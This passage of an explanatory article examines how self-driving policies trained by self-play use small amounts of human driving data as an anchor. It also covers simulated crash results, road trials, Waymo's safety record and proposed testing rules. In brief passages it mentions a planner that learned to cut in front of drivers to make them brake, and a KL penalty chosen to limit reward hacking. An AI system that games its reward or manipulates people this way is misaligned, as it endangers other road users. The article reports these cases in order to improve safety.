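The first term is the usual one for proximal policy optimisation, which pushes the policy $\pi_\theta$ toward more reward. The second is a penalty for differing from the anchor $\tau$ in the situations $o$ that the policy encounters. Its weight $\lambda$ is 0.075. The difference is measured by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

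$$D_{\text{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_a \tau(a)\,\log\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

Suppose the anchor predicts that a person at a narrow gap would brake 80 percent of the time and keep going 20 percent of the time. If the policy has the same probabilities, the divergence is 0. If it brakes half the time, the divergence is 0.19, and if it brakes only 5 percent of the time, the divergence is 1.91. The penalty is therefore small when the policy departs a little from human habits, but large when it almost never does what people usually do.

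On its own, the anchor completes only 37 percent of scenes safely, while the policy trained with it completes 96.8 percent. Cornelisse and colleagues say they don't fully understand how self-play corrects the anchor's mistakes.

In the gap game, a small difference in early behaviour decided which of two workable rules the cars learned. This suggests one reason why so little human data might be enough. An anchor that makes one kind of car slightly more likely to wait could tip the balance toward the human rule, and self-play could then train the cars to follow it without crashing. If so, there only needs to be enough human data to influence which rule the cars learn.

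Anchoring a policy to human data can't teach it a rule that depends on something it doesn't perceive. The published list of inputs includes lanes, painted lines and road edges but no traffic lights or stop signs. These agents might learn to wait for crossing traffic, but they can't learn to wait for a red light.

### What changed in 10,000 scenes?

The researchers tested each policy on 10,000 new scenes in which it drove one car among replayed human traffic. A collision counted as the car's fault if the car was moving toward a vehicle in front of it.

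| Training | Human driving used | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

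Adding 30 minutes of human driving data to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, to less than half the rate of an imitation model trained on about 2,500 times as much data. When SMART was trained on only 30 minutes of data, it caused collisions in 12.5 percent of scenes. Using more than 30 minutes of data with self-play changed the at-fault collision rate only slightly, within the margins of error.

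The total collision rate fell by much less, from 2.7 to 2.0 percent. Collisions that weren't the tested car's fault rose from 0.6 to 1.3 percent, probably because the anchored car drives more slowly and the recorded vehicles behind it can't brake. The 10-minute anchor also reduced at-fault collisions, but it raised the total rate above that of self-play alone, to 3.9 percent. It also predicted human driving much less accurately than the 30-minute anchor did.

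Anchored cars left the road more than twice as often as cars trained by self-play alone. As a result, the share of scenes completed without a collision or leaving the road hardly changed, at 96.7 percent without human data and 96.8 percent with 30 minutes of it. Some of the extra departures may not be real mistakes. When the researchers replayed human drives using only the movements available in the simulator, it recorded the human drivers leaving the road in 1.2 percent of cases, partly because it rounds each movement. A policy that copies people closely could reproduce some of these apparent errors.

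### How hard did the cars hit?

To measure the severity of at-fault collisions, Cornelisse and colleagues estimated how abruptly the impact changed the tested car's velocity. In simplified form, the estimate is

$$\Delta v = 1.1 \times \frac{m_{\text{other}}}{m_{\text{own}} + m_{\text{other}}} \times \text{closing speed}$$

where $m$ is mass. If two equally heavy cars meet at a closing speed of 10 metres per second, each changes velocity by 5.5 metres per second, or about 12 mph. The researchers treat 15 mph as the level above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially.

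Self-play alone produced 213 at-fault collisions, 23.3 percent of them above 15 mph. An anchored policy produced 62, with 2.0 percent above that speed. If these percentages cover every collision, self-play alone had about 50 severe crashes and the anchored policy had about one. The percentages don't correspond exactly to whole numbers of crashes, however, so they may leave a few out. The largest change in velocity fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second.

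Much of this improvement could be due to lower speeds, since slower cars hit things less hard. The improvement is still real, but a speed limit in the reward might have achieved some of it without human data.

The measure also reflects little of the harm to people outside the car. If a 1,500 kg car strikes a 75 kg pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the car's velocity changes by only about 0.5 metres per second, so the collision would rank among the mildest even if it killed the pedestrian.

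### Harder scenes and traffic that reacts

In most of the 10,000 scenes, the tested car barely interacts with other road users, so the researchers picked the 200 scenes in which its recorded path crossed other paths most often. They ran each policy ten times in each of these scenes, then repeated the test in IDM traffic, where the other cars can brake.

| Training | At fault, replayed humans | At fault, IDM traffic |
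|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| With 30-minute anchor | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| With 3-hour anchor | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| With 30-hour anchor | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Imitation (SMART, 52 days) | 2.7% | Not tested |

The anchored policies' advantage in at-fault rate shrank in these hard scenes, although Cornelisse and colleagues write that the margins over rivals stayed the same. Self-play anchored with 30 minutes of human data had a third of the unanchored at-fault rate in ordinary scenes, but slightly more than half of it in the hard ones, where its advantage over SMART also almost disappeared.

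In IDM traffic, the benefit was smaller and less consistent. Among policies trained on 10,000 scenes instead of 50,000, the 30-minute anchor did slightly worse than self-play alone, at 3.5 against 3.2 percent. Anchoring seems to help most when the other cars can't get out of the way. This fits the researchers' impression from videos that anchored cars keep more distance, cut in less and yield more at junctions. Aggressive driving raises the at-fault rate less in IDM traffic, because the cars that get cut off may brake, and the rate doesn't count braking.

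The 30 minutes of human driving are also only part of the recorded data the method uses. The main policies took their maps, starting positions and destinations from 50,000 scenes, or 125 hours of recordings. When a policy with a 30-minute anchor had only 10 scenes to practise in, it caused collisions in 14 percent of the ordinary tests. The method needs a lot of maps and starting positions, although these are much cheaper to collect than good examples of driving.

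### An idea from Diplomacy

Researchers had already tried an anchor in Diplomacy, where the self-trained agent DORA did badly among agents with human habits. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) introduced Diplodocus, an agent that looked for moves with a high value of

$$u(\pi) - \lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$$

where $u$ is the expected result of the game and $\tau$ is a policy that imitates human players. A large $\lambda$ keeps play close to human habits, and a small one leaves the agent free to look for better moves. In training, Diplodocus assumed that players differed in how closely they followed human habits. In actual games, it chose its own moves with a small $\lambda$, so it expected human-like play from others without playing in quite the same way itself.

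The researchers tested Diplodocus in 200 anonymous games involving 62 people, each game with one agent and six people. Two versions scored 27 and 26 percent, well above the average of 14.3 percent, and came first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games. DORA scored 13 percent and came 32nd. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is large. Three expert players, who didn't know which agent was which, each named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

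The team also started self-play from networks trained on human games and then let it run freely. The agent's moves became less and less like people's as training went on, so a human starting point wasn't enough. The pull toward human play had to continue throughout training.

*Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) applied the idea to driving. It also used 30 minutes of human data, but its simulator was so slow that 140 million steps took five days. The 2026 study ran 20 billion steps in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

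In 10,000 unfamiliar scenes with replayed traffic, the anchor reduced collisions from 27.3 to 14.7 percent but increased departures from the road from 7.0 to 9.3 percent. Cornelisse and Vinitsky attribute the rise to poor driving copied from the anchor. Both policies had practised in only 200 scenes, which probably explains much of their high collision rates.

The 2024 study also tested whether agents need self-play, by training some anchored agents only among replayed cars. These agents had fewer collisions than the self-play agents in replayed traffic (11.4 against 14.7 percent) but more when driving among copies of themselves (10.3 against 6.4 percent). The 2026 study found the same pattern at much lower collision rates. So even with an anchor, an agent's collision rate still depends on the traffic it trained with.

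Cornelisse and Vinitsky point out that the anchor has more to do in driving than in Diplomacy. Diplomacy's scoring is fully specified, so the anchor only has to help the agent choose among good ways of playing. The bare driving reward leaves out most of what makes driving good, so the anchor has to supply the rest. They say it is unclear whether a KL penalty can do this.

### What kind of anchor works?

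*SPACeR*, from October 2025, uses a much larger anchor, a traffic model trained on the full Waymo dataset. The anchor's input covers the whole scene, while the policy's input covers only what is near its own car. The policy is about a fiftieth of the anchor's size, and simulations with it run almost ten times as fast.

*SPACeR* tested two ways of using the anchor, a reward for each action the anchor considered likely and a KL penalty. The reward didn't improve realism, which went from 0.70 to 0.69, but the KL penalty raised it to 0.73. With the penalty in place, the researchers could also remove the reward for arriving, and realism rose to 0.74. Without that reward, the agent has no reason to hurry, which removes one cause of speeding.

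The anchor didn't have to be good. A small traffic model that scored 0.64 for realism still produced a policy that scored 0.73, much as the weak 30-minute anchor produced a competent driver. But higher realism barely improved safety. Wu and colleagues list vehicle collision rates of 3.6 percent with *SPACeR*'s anchor and 3.8 percent with ordinary self-play. Cornelisse and colleagues note that the pedestrians and cyclists in *SPACeR*'s main training runs followed recorded paths, so the anchor wasn't the only human influence.

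*SPACeR* and Diplodocus measure the divergence in the opposite direction from the 30-minute study. Suppose people pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time. A policy that always passes on the left receives a moderate penalty of 0.69 under $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$, because it never does anything people don't do. Under $D_{\text{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)$, the penalty grows without limit as the chance of passing on the right approaches zero. The second version preserves more of the variety in human driving, but it also requires the policy to keep some probability on the anchor's mistakes.

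*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (February 2026) uses this second version to move a policy from one city to another. In its main example, the researchers trained a policy to imitate drivers in Boston, then trained it further by self-play on maps of Singapore, where people drive on the left. They kept the original Boston policy as the anchor, and the only rewards were 1 for arriving and −0.75 for crashing or leaving the road. The only information they used about Singapore was the map and general facts such as speed limits and traffic density.

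The Boston policy reached its destination in 42 percent of Singapore scenes before this training and in over 90 percent after it. Its realism score, measured against Singapore drivers, rose from 0.68 to about 0.77. The researchers chose the KL penalty partly to limit reward hacking, since a policy that has to keep some probability on human actions is less able to exploit gaps in the reward. But the anchor here had learned from people who drive on the opposite side of the road from Singapore drivers, so self-play also had to correct the anchor.

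### The case for using no demonstrations

Wu and colleagues object that an anchor stops self-play from exploring beyond recorded driving habits. Their system, *TerraZero*, learned without any demonstrations. They tested it on InterPlan, a benchmark that adds construction zones, accident sites, jaywalking pedestrians and other unusual situations to recorded city scenes. On a set of 80 scenes, *TerraZero* scored 70.9 out of 100, the highest of the planners they compared. The next best, a rule-based planner, scored 63.7, and the best purely imitation-based planner scored 37.0. On a larger set of 335 scenes, *TerraZero* scored 71.3.

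Few recordings contain such situations, so an imitation policy has little to copy and an anchor would help little. *TerraZero* trains its planner among simulated traffic cones, crashed cars and jaywalkers, and Wu and colleagues attribute the result to this training. The success therefore depends on designers who anticipated the kinds of hazard in the test. They also wrote a detailed reward modelled on Gigaflow's, randomised its weights, added traffic controlled by formulas, and programmed the simulator to check whether cars stop at stop signs. They trained the main planner on 16 server graphics cards.

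*TerraZero* also learned to drive on the left without examples. Wu and colleagues trained one policy only on maps of American cities and tested it in Singapore, where it scored 0.747 for realism, compared with 0.748 for a policy whose training had included Singapore. The reward favoured driving in the direction of the lane, which the map specifies, so the policy learned to follow the lanes instead of keeping to one side. The Boston imitation policy, which had learned from people who always kept right, failed in most Singapore scenes before self-play retraining.

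A map can show which side of the road to drive on, but not who should go first when two cars meet between rows of parked vans. *TerraZero* doesn't directly address this question, and neither InterPlan nor the realism score tests it separately. Wu and colleagues haven't run *TerraZero* on a real vehicle or compared it with the 30-minute method.

*TerraZero* compares its results with those of *SPACeR*, using the same realism measure. For vehicles, the two scored almost the same, at 0.740 for *TerraZero* and 0.741 for *SPACeR*, and *TerraZero*'s vehicles collided in only 0.6 percent of cases. For pedestrians and cyclists, *SPACeR* scored higher, at 0.729 compared with 0.688 for *TerraZero*. One possible reason is that pedestrians and cyclists follow lanes and signals less strictly than drivers do, so designers have fewer written rules to turn into rewards.

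## Would such agents be safe on roads with people?

A policy trained by self-play would meet pedestrians and cyclists on real streets, and simulators tend to reproduce them less well than cars. No developer appears to have published a crash record for such a policy on public roads. The evidence on safety so far comes from simulated tests, a few road trials, and robotaxis that learned partly from human driving.

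### What simulated tests leave out

The two usual kinds of test traffic can bias safety results in opposite directions. Replayed drivers can't brake in response to the car being tested, which may make it look more dangerous than it is. Cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) never get distracted, so an aggressive car may look safe among them.

Fault rules can also hide what a pushy car does to others. Suppose it moves into a lane 8 metres ahead of another car while driving 5 metres per second more slowly. The driver behind takes a second to react, which leaves a gap of 3 metres, and then has to brake hard, at about 4.2 metres per second squared, to avoid a crash. A test that counts only collisions would miss this. If the gap is 5 metres to begin with, the cars touch before the driver can brake, but most benchmarks don't count this collision against the pushy car because it was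 hit from behind.

Sisask and colleagues found cases like this when they reviewed 56 of their policies' failures in Waymax. In 11 percent of the failures, the policy moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it from the side or from behind. In another 14 percent, a vehicle braked and the policy ran into it. The researchers conclude that their policies rely too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. Cornelisse and colleagues write that neither industry nor academia has settled what would make a fair test of collision avoidance, beyond simple fault rules.

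Pedestrians are often the least realistic road users in training. In *DriveZero*, they repeat recorded movements and, like those in the Tartu simulator, never step back from a car that comes too close. *TerraTransfer* (2026), which uses a self-play policy to teach a camera-based driver, trains only the vehicles, and the simulator places the pedestrians.

Most of these policies also train with error-free information about their surroundings, which no real detector provides. The detector on the Tartu team's car doesn't distinguish pedestrians from vehicles, so the researchers left object type out of the policy's input, and the policy has to infer it from each object's size and speed.

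### Moving from a simulator to a car

Few policies trained in simulators drive a full-size vehicle. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) gives two reasons. The policies depend on scene descriptions that only a simulator can supply, and they learn how hard to steer and brake from a simulated car that responds differently from a real one.

The second problem appears even when a policy moves between simulators. The Tartu policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the researchers varied how strongly each training vehicle responded to its controls, by up to 10 percent in either direction. The policies' inputs did not include this variation. Wu and colleagues use similar variation but warn that it doesn't fully prepare a policy for real tyres, suspension and air resistance.

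*Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) avoids some of this difficulty by keeping a virtual car and a real one aligned. With this method, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, though not by self-play, drove the real car without further training. The two cars stayed close together, but the researchers have not yet tested higher speeds.

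For the problem of what the car can see, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, developed a method with three stages:

1. A small policy learns by self-play from lists of numbers, with reward weights that vary from car to car, much as in Gigaflow.
2. A larger network learns from this policy while looking at simple drawings in which cars are boxes and lanes are flat strips. The larger network drives every vehicle in the scene, and in each situation it gets into, the small policy supplies the path it should have taken.
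3. The researchers show the network real camera images alongside drawings of the same scenes. They adjust only the part that reads images, until a photograph and its drawing lead to nearly the same plan.

Researchers tested the trained driver in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from recordings and produces realistic camera views. In a comparison using a simpler network, the version that practised among copies of itself scored 33.2. The version that practised as the only learning car in each scene scored 30.1, and the one trained by plain imitation scored 18.6. Most of the improvement over imitation came from training the network on the results of its own mistakes, and practising among copies added a modest benefit.

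The best version scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same kind of network trained on human driving. But it completed only half of its route on average, so neither network was close to ready for the road.

A score that rewards finishing the route can favour the more dangerous driver. In the hardest scenes, where other road users try to cause collisions, the imitation network scored 32.5 and the self-play network 21.6. Rowe and colleagues watched examples and found that the imitation network tended to drive fast, which happened to get it past its attackers, while the self-play network gave way to them and often got stuck. Across all the scenes, the imitation network was moving at an average of 5.27 metres per second when it collided, and the self-play network at 1.95. For cars of equal weight, the faster one carries about seven times as much energy into the crash.

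The method leaves some perception problems unsolved. The drawings contain no debris, bad weather or glare. The small policy also receives information about vehicles that the camera can't see, so the larger network sometimes learns from it to brake for vehicles that aren't visible. During training, pedestrians and cyclists repeat recorded movements.

### Has a self-play policy driven on a real road?

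Xiaomi has put such an agent on a small fleet of cars. *DriveZero* describes the agent's policy, which trained by self-play on scenes from the company's driving logs. The logs supplied starting positions and destinations but no driving to copy. To prepare the policy for imperfect sensors, the team mixed recorded output from the cars' perception systems into training. The policy then controlled a car on a crowded city road, while separate programs detected objects, mapped the lanes and chose the route.

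This shows that such a policy can drive in real traffic, which simulations alone couldn't establish. But the team published a demonstration video without stating how far the cars drove or how often a person had to take over, so we can't tell how often the policy drove badly.

*EponaX* (2026) provides the kind of figures that are missing. Its developers drove its policy three times around each of four routes in Shanghai and counted every intervention, though the paper doesn't present the policy as a product of self-play.

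| Route | All interventions | Safety-related interventions per 100 km |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 18 | 10.3 |
| R2 | 16 | 3.4 |
| R3 | 18 | 3.4 |
| R4 | 12 | 3.3 |

Over about 240 km, a person intervened 64 times, or about once every 4 km. About 80 percent of the interventions involved rules and navigation, mainly wrong responses to traffic lights and wrong lanes. The other 12, an average of one every 20 km, involved safety problems such as turns that were too wide. The first route was three times as bad as the others by this measure, so a developer could make the same system look much better or worse by choosing where to test it.

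Two suppliers of self-driving technology say they use self-play in their products. Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) describes a training system called Artificial Community Intelligence, in which simulated cars, buses and pedestrians interact on maps of real roads. Shashua, the company's chief executive, was one of the three researchers who showed in 2016 why rare crashes are hard to learn from. *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, 2026) quotes his claim that the idea is now "fully productized" and can produce a billion hours of training overnight. That is about 12 times the driving in Gigaflow's entire training run.

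PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar approach for heavy trucks. The company makes its simulated traffic difficult, for example by telling 60 percent of the drivers to change lanes at the same time. Its system also draws on more than 7 million miles (11 million km) of expert human driving.

Both companies keep a separate safety layer. In PlusAI's trucks, the learned part proposes several paths, and another program rejects any that would lead to a collision or break other basic limits. This is sensible, and close to what Shashua and his colleagues recommended in 2016. But with the safety layer in place, even an excellent road record wouldn't show how safe the self-play policy is by itself. Neither company gives crash or intervention rates for the part that learned by self-play.

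### What happens when people meet a car that always yields?

People adapt to the drivers around them, which recorded traffic can't do. Adam Millard-Ball explored this with game theory in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). In its simplest form, the argument is that a pedestrian gains $b$ by crossing first, loses $c$ if a car hits them, and expects the driver to fail to stop with probability $q$. Stepping out pays if

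$$q\,c < b$$

If being hit is a million times as bad as waiting, a pedestrian who thinks this way steps out only when the risk is below one in a million. With human drivers, who may be looking at a phone, the risk is often higher. With a car that reliably stops, $q$ is close to zero and stepping out is nearly always the better choice. Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians could act with impunity around cautious automated cars. This could make city streets more pleasant to walk in, but it would also slow the cars down and might discourage people from using them.

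Early field evidence did not show people exploiting driverless cars. For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues hid a driver inside a costume that looked like a car seat and observed 67 people at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. People believed the car had no driver but mostly dealt with it smoothly, except when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to step out. The car was unfamiliar to them, though, and Millard-Ball's argument applies to people who have learned from experience that such cars always stop.

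Later evidence points to a different difficulty. In *The Halting Problem* (2023), Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen studied publicly posted videos of Waymo cars and Teslas using the company's driver-assistance software. Some of the cars failed to yield when they should have, and others failed to go when somebody had yielded to them. A driver who waves a car through and sees it stay put may then go just as the car starts to move. The researchers chose revealing moments from the videos, so they can't say how common these misunderstandings are.

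The opposite danger is a car that exploits people. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) shows how this can arise. Its planner used a model of how a person would respond to each of its possible moves. It learned to merge in front of a driver to make the driver slow down. At a junction, it backed up slightly to encourage the other driver to go first. People in a driving simulator responded much as the planner predicted.

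The same ability therefore produced one courteous manoeuvre and one that could easily become abusive. A self-play agent can learn this ability without an explicit model of people if its copies always yield.

Commercial pressure also favours assertive cars. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that Waymo had made its robotaxis more assertive, partly because passive driving disrupted traffic in San Francisco. A company whose cars got stuck whenever someone challenged them, like the self-play network in HUGSIM, would have the same reason to make them more assertive. It may therefore end up running a different policy from the one that was safest in simulation.

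### Lessons from the robotaxis already in service

Waymo's record shows that driverless cars can have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) describes the company's own analysis of 271 million driverless miles (437 million km). Waymo estimates that its cars were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, with larger reductions for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the overall reduction as 82%.

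These two figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo, or one every 2.4 million km, and 1,026 for human drivers, or one every 430,000 km. Waymo's distance happens to be close to the 3 million km between incidents in Gigaflow's long test, but Gigaflow's agents never drove around real people.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar conclusion. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*). *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (Carscoops, 2026) singles out Austin as an exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for automated cars are much harder to sort through than those for human drivers. These objections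 could change the size of the advantage, but only a large error would erase a gap of two thirds or more.

Waymo's record shows what a complete system can achieve and how much driving it takes to prove it. But none of this is direct evidence about self-play, because Waymo's cars learn partly from human driving and also rely on other safeguards.

If a car has $\lambda$ injury crashes per kilometre on average, its chance of driving $n$ kilometres without one is

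$$P = e^{-\lambda n}$$

This chance falls to 5 percent when $n$ is about $3/\lambda$. A car only as safe as the human drivers in Waymo's comparison would have a 5 percent chance of driving 1.3 million km without an injury crash. To show with the usual 95 percent confidence that its car was safer than people, a developer would need to drive it at least that far without an injury crash. Deaths are rarer, at roughly one per 130 million km on American roads, so the same test for deaths would take nearly 400 million km. No published road trial of a self-play policy comes close to these distances.

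### What crash rates don't reveal

Waymo's freeway problems show that a car can have a low crash rate and still fail repeatedly in one kind of situation. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break, in which officers hold back the traffic behind them.

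The DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May, when Waymo's cars drove into construction zones, and in June the company recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to prevent more of them. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo responded to the November order by pausing freeway rides in every market, although the order applies only to California. The DMV will keep the restriction in place until the company demonstrates an effective fix.

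Waymo's cars also repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children, and the company announced a software recall in December 2025. Passing a stopped bus puts children in danger, but crash counts don't include it unless the car hits someone.

Self-play may be especially prone to this kind of failure. Just as the Tartu policy ignored stop signs because it wasn't penalized for running them, another policy may ignore a closed lane or a stopped bus. Designers can add cones, buses and police officers to a simulator, but only if they think of them.

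Regulators have begun collecting evidence on such offences. The California State Assembly (2026) describes the rules the DMV adopted in April 2026 as the most significant update since the state first allowed driverless testing and deployment in 2018. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists stricter safety criteria for permits, standards for remote staff and broader data reporting.

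Under the new rules, police can cite a company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. This gives the company a reason to fix dangerous behaviour before anyone is hurt. Companies must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and officials can order cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes.

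California also publishes how far companies' test cars drive and how often a safety driver takes control. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) gives a total of more than 9 million miles for one year. A company testing a self-play policy there would have to report at least some of the figures missing from the Xiaomi trial.

### Should a safe car drive like a person?

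The best argument for human-like driving is that people can predict it. PlusAI says a car can obey the law and still confuse the drivers around it, who may hesitate and then make a sudden move. Its example is a cautious driver who does something unexpected and gets hit from behind. The cars trained with 30 minutes of human data also had more collisions that weren't their fault, but they were driving among replayed cars that couldn't brake.

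Human-like driving can also keep traffic moving. If everyone at a busy junction edges forward to show that they want to go, a car that waits for a completely clear road may wait a long time. The drivers behind it may then overtake in a dangerous place. A car that edges forward slowly shows other people what it is going to do and still has time to stop.

Such agents might not be safe, because people often drive badly. Suppose a child steps out in front of a car travelling at the 50 km/h limit. With a reaction time of one second and brakes that slow it at 7 metres per second squared, the car stops in about 28 metres. An identical car doing 60 km/h, because most of the traffic does, would still be moving at about 40 km/h at that point. That is fast enough to kill the child, even though matching human speeds would improve the car's realism score.

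A machine may also have good reasons to drive differently from a person. It doesn't get tired, and it can watch in every direction at once. *DriveZero* includes examples in which a human driver hesitates or stays stopped although the road ahead looks clear, while the company's camera-based planner drives on smoothly. The planner scored 95.3 on this benchmark, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers. The drivers who hesitated may have been wasting time, or they may have noticed something the recording doesn't contain, such as a pedestrian's glance towards the road. The benchmark rewards progress whether or not the driver had such a reason to wait.

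It makes sense to copy only some human driving habits. A car should slow down early enough for others to see that it is yielding, stop where they expect, and move off promptly when someone lets it go, because these habits help people coordinate with it. Speeding and following too closely don't help with coordination, and they make any mistake more dangerous. The hardest case is a road where nearly everyone drives a little over the limit, because a much slower car forces others to brake or overtake. Even there, a designer can let the car keep to the right-hand lane or choose a different route before allowing it to speed.

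Adjustable driving styles make the choice more urgent. In October 2025, Tesla offered a faster, more aggressive setting called Mad Max in its driver-assistance software. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration contacted the company for more information and stressed that the person behind the wheel remained responsible. Relying on that person's responsibility doesn't work for a driverless car, and it does little for a cyclist beside the car, who had no say in the setting.

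### What should developers have to show?

Before a self-play policy drives among the public, its developers should test it with partners it did not train with. These should include policies from other training runs and other companies, as well as people in driving simulators, who can hesitate, bluff and change their minds. Each person should encounter the car many times, since it may take several encounters to discover that it always gives way. Developers could then run road trials with a safety driver and publish the distance, routes and every intervention before any wider use.

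Developers should report how severe each collision was for everyone involved, including people outside the car. They should also count near misses, which happen far more often than crashes and so provide evidence sooner. One useful measure is the time between a pedestrian leaving a spot and the car reaching it. If that time is half a second, most people would call it a near miss, but a test that counts only collisions would record a success.

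The cost to other road users needs a measure of its own. A simulator can run the same scene twice, once with the tested car and once without it, and compare how hard a nearby vehicle has to brake:

$$B = \max(0,\; b_{\text{with}} - b_{\text{without}})$$

In the earlier example, the driver behind the pushy car had to brake at 4.2 metres per second squared. If that driver wouldn't have braked at all on an empty road, all of that braking counts against the pushy car, even though nobody crashed. Similar comparisons could show how long the car makes others wait, or how far a cyclist has to swerve. These comparisons require simulated road users who react realistically, which is another reason to improve the simulated pedestrians. Developers can't rerun a scene in road trials, but they could count how often vehicles brake hard just after the car moves in front of them.

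Each traffic rule needs its own test. Sisask and colleagues hid the stop lines, which is a good model because it can expose a policy that gives way for the wrong reason. They haven't found a general algorithm that can decide whether a car yielded properly at a stop line, so people will have to review some of the driving. For red lights, they suggest penalising the car for driving through the junction as well as for crossing the line, which would remove the benefit of a detour through the oncoming lane.

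Finally, someone has to be accountable for the style weights, because reward conditioning lets a company make a patient driver aggressive without retraining it. Gigaflow's long test used only cautious settings, so it isn't evidence that other settings are safe. Developers should therefore test every setting they intend to use, lock out the rest, and record which one was active before each crash or near miss. Passengers could reasonably choose how gently the car brakes on an empty road, but they shouldn't be able to choose how much risk it imposes on a pedestrian. A company that wants to change that risk setting should first have to show a regulator new test results.
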